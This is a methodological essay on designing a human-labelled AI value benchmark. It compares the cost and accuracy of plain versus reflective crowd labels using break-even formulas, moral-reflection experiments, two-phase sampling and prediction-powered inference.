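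Ethics review mostly adds staff time and delay. Prolific advises researchers to describe their pay, consent procedure, survey software and data storage in the application, and leaves the remaining requirements to each institution's committee. Twenty hours of preparation at $40 an hour would cost $800. Approval could easily take longer than collecting the labels. The code preference study needed no further ethics procedures because it gathered no demographic or identifying information. A value benchmark can rarely avoid them this way, since its builder usually wants to know respondents' age, country and other traits to check whom the answers represent.

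## When is a reflective label worth more than several plain ones?

In the running example, a label with a paragraph of reasons costs as much as seven plain labels. Buying more plain labels brings an item's average closer to what the whole population would answer on first reading, but not to what people would answer after reading a briefing or working out their reasons. If those two averages differ by 8 percentage points, a survey of a million quick answers will still be 8 points off. Reflective labels remove this gap, but the same money buys fewer of them, so their average has a larger random error.

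### How large does the gap have to be?

Suppose a builder wants to know what share of people would call an action acceptable after reflection. The money set aside for one item buys K plain labels or, if a reflective label costs r times as much, K/r reflective ones. Let s² be the variance of individual answers, which is 0.25 for a two-option item with an even split, and let b be the gap between the plain average and the reflective average. The mean squared error adds the random error to the square of any constant error:

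plain labels: s²/K + b²

reflective labels: rs²/K

The reflective labels therefore have the lower error when

b² > s²(r − 1)/K

With r = 3, K = 50 and an even split, the right-hand side is 0.25 × 2/50 = 0.01, so the gap must exceed 10 percentage points. If the gap is smaller, the average of 50 plain labels is usually closer to the reflective average than the average of 17 reflective labels is, even though the plain labels measure the wrong thing.

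Putting the running example's prices into the formula gives these break-even gaps:

| Design | Price relative to a plain label (r) | Labels for $10.75 | Break-even gap, even split | Break-even gap, 90–10 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One briefing for every five items | 1.45 | 34 | 4.7 points | 2.8 points |
| One sentence of reasons | 2.4 | 21 | 8.4 points | 5.0 points |
| One briefing for every item | 3.2 | 16 | 10.5 points | 6.3 points |
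| A paragraph of reasons | 7.3 | 7 | 17.7 points | 10.6 points |
| Briefing for every item, paragraph and retest | 23 | 2 | 33.5 points | 20.1 points |

The table assumes that people disagree as much after reflection as before. It also leaves out the cost of writing the briefings, and one $120 briefing costs as much as 558 plain labels.

Reflective labels are more worthwhile with a bigger budget, because random error shrinks as K grows and the gap doesn't. With money for 400 plain labels per item, a paragraph is worth its cost once the gap reaches 6 points, down from 17.7. The average over all 1,000 items has so little random error that, at r = 3, a gap of less than one point is enough to justify reflection, provided it moves most items in the same direction. Reflective labels are therefore easier to justify for a benchmark's overall score than for its individual items.

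### How far do briefings and reasons move the average?

To measure the gap between answers given with and without a briefing, researchers would have to randomly assign people to answer the same items under each condition. The informed surveys described earlier had a different purpose. Their closest comparison is between the long and short Maryland surveys on AI, whose results differed by one to six points, but those surveys also differed in wording and date.

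The preparatory conversation that Munir and colleagues tested comes closer, because they compared it with a control group. It raised the average harm rating and increased the share of "clearly harmful" ratings from 9.5% to 17.3%. In a ten-item session, the conversation would raise the price of a label from 28 cents to about 61 cents. For an answer this uncommon, the break-even gap at that price is about 5 points, so the observed gap of 7.8 points would justify the expense. The gap would probably be smaller with less ambiguous posts.

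Asking for reasons has a smaller effect. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, ran three experiments with 917 people in the final samples. Each person said whether the action in each of 48 short dilemmas was acceptable. One group had instructions to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and expected to explain some of them at the end. Another had instructions to trust their gut reactions. In some dilemmas a moral norm forbade the action and in others a norm required it, and the benefits of acting were either greater or smaller than the costs. The table shows how many percentage points more or less often the reasons group accepted the action:

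| Type of dilemma | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the action, benefits greater | −1.8 | −0.7 | −4.0 |
| Norm forbids the action, costs greater | −2.8 | −4.2 | −2.7 |
| Norm requires the action, benefits greater | +3.6 | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Norm requires the action, costs greater | +7.6 | −1.4 | +2.3 |

People who thought about reasons paid more attention to moral norms in all three experiments, according to a statistical model fitted to the answers. But eight of the twelve shifts are under 3 points, and only one exceeds 5. The top row contains the classic dilemmas in which harming one person saves several, and none of its changes was statistically significant. An ordinary survey doesn't tell people to trust their gut, so its answers may differ even less from those of the reasons group. However, each figure is an average over 12 dilemmas, so answers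 to a single dilemma may have shifted more.

Thinking about reasons also adds little time. In the first experiment, after Ng and colleagues removed unusually slow participants, the reasons group spent only 5% longer on the dilemmas. With that much extra time, the break-even gap is under 2 points. If the five explanations at the end took a minute each, it rises to 4 points. An instruction to think about reasons, with few or no written answers, could therefore be worth the extra time where a compulsory paragraph wouldn't be.

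The instruction to reflect has to come before the answer. Ng and colleagues describe earlier studies by Stanley and colleagues in which people who judged a dilemma and then evaluated reasons for or against their choice rarely changed it.

Other attempts to make people reflect have produced mostly null results. In *On Second Thought* (2021), Kneer, Colaço and colleagues tested four ways to encourage reflection in five experiments with over 1,800 people. Some participants had to wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, some expected double pay for a correct answer, some knew they would have to explain their answers in detail, and some solved a mathematical puzzle first. The questions were about knowledge, belief and the meaning of names, such as whether someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock knows what time it is. Kneer and colleagues report some sign of an effect in two of 18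 comparisons with a control group, and one of those was not significant when tested separately.

These null results are better evidence against large shifts than against the smaller ones that matter here. In the first experiment, each group had 32 to 39 people. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 23 points, so a 10-point gap could easily have gone unnoticed. The questions also had little to do with values.

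A well-known positive result on moral questions has not held up either. In 2012, Paxton and colleagues found that people judging moral dilemmas were more willing to accept harm for the greater good if they had first solved puzzles with tempting wrong answers. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a record of replication attempts, lists two failed attempts to reproduce the study.

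Together, the moral experiments suggest that thinking about reasons shifts averages by a few points, which is too little for a compulsory paragraph to break even on a single item at K = 50. The size of the shift from factual briefings is much less certain. One-sided information can move people further than their own thinking does, as GPT-4o's arguments did in the study of everyday questions.

### Why can many people change their answers while the average stays put?

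When people switch answers on a two-option item, the average moves by the difference between the numbers who switch in each direction. If 14 people in a hundred switch, the average shifts by at most 14 points, when they all go the same way. It shifts by 10 points if 12 go one way and 2 the other, and by 4 points if 9 switch from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" and 5 switch the opposite way.

Boerstler and colleagues cite a range of 8 to 20% for the share of people who switch sides on sacrificial dilemmas without any briefing. If 15% of people switch after a briefing, a builder can't attribute all of those changes to the briefing, because some people would have switched anyway.

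On a rating scale, the answers can also spread out while the average barely changes. Munir and colleagues found that the average harm rating for posts about gender was 2.94 without the conversation and 2.88 with it, but ratings varied more after the conversation and people found the posts more relevant to their own lives. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same. There were only six to ten posts per topic, so these patterns may not hold elsewhere. But a builder who compares full distributions should check whether the distribution changed, because the break-even formula uses only the average.

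A pilot can measure the gap between the plain and reflective shares, but this is hard to do for a single item. Measuring one item's gap to within 10 points takes about 190 people in each group, or roughly $174 if one group reads a separate briefing. It is more useful to average the squared gap over many items and subtract the part due to random error. With 100 items and 50 people per group, this costs about $4,500 plus writing costs. If the typical gap is 10 points, so that b² is 0.01, the estimate of b² will have a margin of about 0.005.

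### Are reflective answers the right target?

The break-even formula counts b as an error in the plain labels, which assumes that the reflective answer is the one worth knowing. Kneer and colleagues discuss philosophers who would agree, because they think only careful judgments about a case count as evidence and quick survey answers can be ignored. Kneer and colleagues dispute that view, partly because reflection changed so little in their experiments. They also warn against defining reflection so strictly that no survey answer could qualify, and note that asking for reasons can make some biases worse.

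The formula compares the two kinds of label only after the builder has decided what the benchmark should measure, so it doesn't settle this dispute. If the builder wants to know what people think now, b becomes an error in the reflective labels instead of the plain ones. The reflective labels' mean squared error is then b² + rs²/K, which is always higher than the plain labels' s²/K, so they are never worth the extra cost.

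"After reflection" is also too vague a target to measure. In the third experiment by Ng and colleagues, people told to think about their intuitions accepted the action in an average of 4.78 of the 12 classic dilemmas, close to the 4.68 for people who trusted their gut. People who thought about reasons accepted 4.20. The difference between the two kinds of thinking was not quite significant, but a builder still has to specify the procedure. Munir and colleagues warn that someone could manufacture the labels they want by choosing a procedure that shifts judgments. A builder can reduce that risk by publishing the procedure and the briefings before collecting any answers.

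### Can a few reflective labels correct many plain ones?

A builder doesn't have to choose one kind of label for the whole benchmark. Survey statisticians use a method called two-phase sampling:

1. Collect plain labels for all the items.
2. Draw a random subset of the items and collect reflective labels for those too.
3. Within the subset, subtract the plain average from the reflective average.
4. Add this difference to the plain average for the whole benchmark.

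For example, suppose people giving plain answers call the behaviour acceptable 62% of the time across all 1,000 items. In a random subset of 200, the plain average is 61% and the reflective average is 55%, so the correction is −6 points. The estimated reflective average for the whole benchmark is therefore 62 − 6 = 56%.

The best share of items to put in the subset is

√( ((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × (c1/c2) )

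c1 is the cost of an item's plain labels, c2 is the cost of its reflective labels, and ρ is the correlation between plain and reflective scores across items. If ρ is high, an item's plain score predicts its reflective score well, so it is enough to collect reflective labels for a small subset of items.

The formula comes from balancing two sources of random error. If σ² is the variance of the reflective scores across items, N the number of items and n the number in the subset, the corrected average has a variance of

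σ² × ( ρ²/N + (1 − ρ²)/n )

The plain labels account for the variation they can predict, and the subset has to account for the rest. Minimising this variance for a fixed total cost gives the share above. For the result to hold strictly, the fourth step must also scale the plain scores so that they count for less when they predict poorly. The result also depends on treating the benchmark's items as a sample of all the questions the builder might have asked.

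With ρ = 0.9 and a cost ratio of 0.17, the calculation is √((0.19/0.81) × 0.17) = √0.04 = 0.2, or one item in five. Paragraphs in the running example have a slightly lower cost ratio of 0.14, which gives 18%. If 200 items get paragraphs and all 1,000 get plain labels, the labels cost about $26,350. Getting the same precision from paragraphs alone would take 568 randomly chosen items and cost about $44,300.

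This saving depends on a high correlation, ρ. The formula assumes the builder buys plain labels for every item, but skipping them may be cheaper. At a cost ratio of 0.17, two-phase sampling saves money only if ρ is above 0.70.

Random error limits how high ρ can be. If item scores vary with a standard deviation of 25 points and each item has 50 labels, ρ can't exceed about 0.94, even if reflection changes nothing. In a benchmark of disputed items, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the limit is about 0.68. Plain labels then predict so little that the builder might as well buy only reflective ones.

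Asking the same people for both answers would make the correction more precise. If 14% of them switch, the difference on one item has a standard error of about 5 points with 50 people, compared with 10 points for two separate groups of 50. But people tend to stick to an answer they have already given, as in the studies by Stanley and colleagues, so this design may underestimate the gap.

Two-phase sampling corrects the benchmark's overall score but not the labels on individual items. In the example, the average fell by 6 points, but one item may have fallen by 20 and another risen by 10. Subtracting 6 points from every item would make some labels less accurate. The benchmark can show how people judge a particular dilemma after reflection only if that dilemma was in the subset.

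The same method can correct a model's score. The builder calculates the gap between the model's answers and people's plain answers on every item, and the gap between the model's answers and people's reflective answers on the subset. The correction differs for each model, but the human answers can be reused for all of them.

### How does this relate to prediction-powered inference?

Researchers who evaluate AI systems use a closely related method called prediction-powered inference. It combines many machine predictions with a smaller set of trusted human answers, which show how far off the predictions are on average. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that the method can weight the predictions to minimise random error, so that the combined estimate is at least as precise as one from the human answers alone. In a value benchmark, plain labels can replace the machine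 predictions.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) allow for this kind of substitution in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*. They call the cheap source a weak rater and the expensive one a strong rater, and either can be a person or a machine. Earlier work fixed the ratio of expensive to cheap ratings in advance, but they calculate the best ratio from the prices and the weak rater's errors. Their formula matches the one above if the weak rater's mean squared error equals the unexplained part of the variance, (1 − ρ²)σ².

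ρ and σ² are unknown until some reflective labels are collected. *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference* (2026), which derives the same kind of square-root rule for a different estimate, first spends part of the budget measuring the variances, then divides the rest. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) also uses a small initial set of labels to decide how to split a budget between types of human judgment with different prices. For a value benchmark, the first 50 items of a random subset could be used to estimate ρ and σ².

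A builder could also combine more than two kinds of label, such as plain answers, answers with a sentence and answers with a briefing. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a method for dividing a budget among several sources. As the budget grows, the method moves from the cheap sources to the more expensive and accurate ones. This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which a larger K lowers the gap at which reflection is worth its cost.

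Fixing the number of labels in advance may be wasteful if the only question is which of two models is closer to people. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes a sequential procedure that uses human labels when the cheaper AI scores are not enough, and keeps the chances of both kinds of wrong conclusion below set limits. A builder could try to adapt it to use reflective labels where it now uses human ones.

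Plain human labels probably predict reflective answers much better than a language model's answers do, because they already show how people disagree. A model's answers cost almost nothing, so even a moderate correlation might make them worth using in place of plain labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets the minimum for using a model as a judge at ρ² = 0.2, a correlation of about 0.45. But a model seems to add little on many survey questions. In *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared models' answers with people's and found that the best weight for the model's answers was zero on 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. On divisive political subjects, the model often gave nearly the same answer for every respondent.

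### Should only contested items get reflective labels?

People change their answers mainly on contested items, so it seems sensible to collect reflective labels only for those. This would also avoid paying for paragraphs on cases that nearly everyone finds obvious.

Disagreement among plain labels is an imperfect guide to which items need reflective labels. People may split evenly on a dilemma both before and after a briefing, so the plain labels were good enough. On another item, 90% may condemn a medical trial because they assume that the patients didn't know the risks. If the briefing explains that the patients did know, opinion could reverse. This item needs reflective labels far more than the evenly split one, even though most of its plain labels agree.

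Ye and Yoganarasimhan make the same point about surveys that combine human and model answers. They show that if all questions are equally important, the number of human answers a question gets should be proportional to √(A/c), where c is the price of a human answer and A is the variance that remains after the researcher has made the best use of the model's predictions. A question on which people disagree therefore needs few extra human answers if the model predicts how each person will answer.

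They estimated A for new questions from the wording, using earlier surveys as a guide. Their full method reduced the mean squared error by 11.4% in one survey and 10.5% in the other, compared with dividing human answers equally and ignoring the model. Most of the improvement came from moving human answers to different questions. Even with perfect knowledge of A, the reduction would have been only 14.5% and 17.1%. If value benchmarks behave similarly, a builder who picks items at random loses little accuracy.

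Leaving out the uncontested items altogether can do more harm. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 items are contested, and that reflection lowers approval by 8 points on those and by 2 points on the other 700. The true average change is 3.8 points. If the builder corrects only the contested items, the overall score falls by 2.4 points and remains 1.4 points too high. If the builder applies the 8-point correction to all 1,000 items, the score falls by 8 points, which is 4.2 too many. Without reflective labels on any of the 700, the builder cannot tell which error is larger.

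Checking a random sample of the uncontested items corrects this error. The builder multiplies the average change on the contested items by 0.3, multiplies the average change in the random sample by 0.7, and adds the two. A check of 100 items, with 50 new respondents each, adds an error of about one point either way and costs $7,800 with paragraphs. A check of 20 items would cost less than $1,600, but it would add an error of more than two points, which is larger than the error it was meant to correct.

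Angelopoulos and colleagues derive a more general rule. They send each item to the strong rater with a probability proportional to the weak rater's typical error on items of that kind. Items with very large expected errors always go to the strong rater, and no item has a probability of zero. To keep the average unbiased, they divide each correction by the item's probability, so a correction to an item that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. In their experiments, the approach helped most when some items were much harder than others.

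Suppose plain and reflective scores typically differ by 14 points on the contested items and by 7 points on the others, including random error. Contested items should then be twice as likely to enter the subset. If the subset has 200 items, about 92 will be contested and 108 will not. More than half of the reflective labels would go to uncontested items, which the simpler rule leaves out, because there are so many of these items.

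Selecting items by their plain labels can also make reflection look more effective than it is. Suppose an item has a true split of 90–10, but by chance only seven of the first ten people agree, so the builder classes it as contested. If the next 40 people split 90–10, the plain share over all 50 is 86%. A reflective share of 90% then looks like a shift of 4 points, although nobody's opinion has changed. Over many such items, reflection would seem to increase agreement even if it had no effect. To report how reflection affects contested items, a builder should therefore leave the ten labels used for selection out of the comparison. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* gives similar advice for AI judges, recommending that researchers tune a judge on different data from the data they use to correct its errors.
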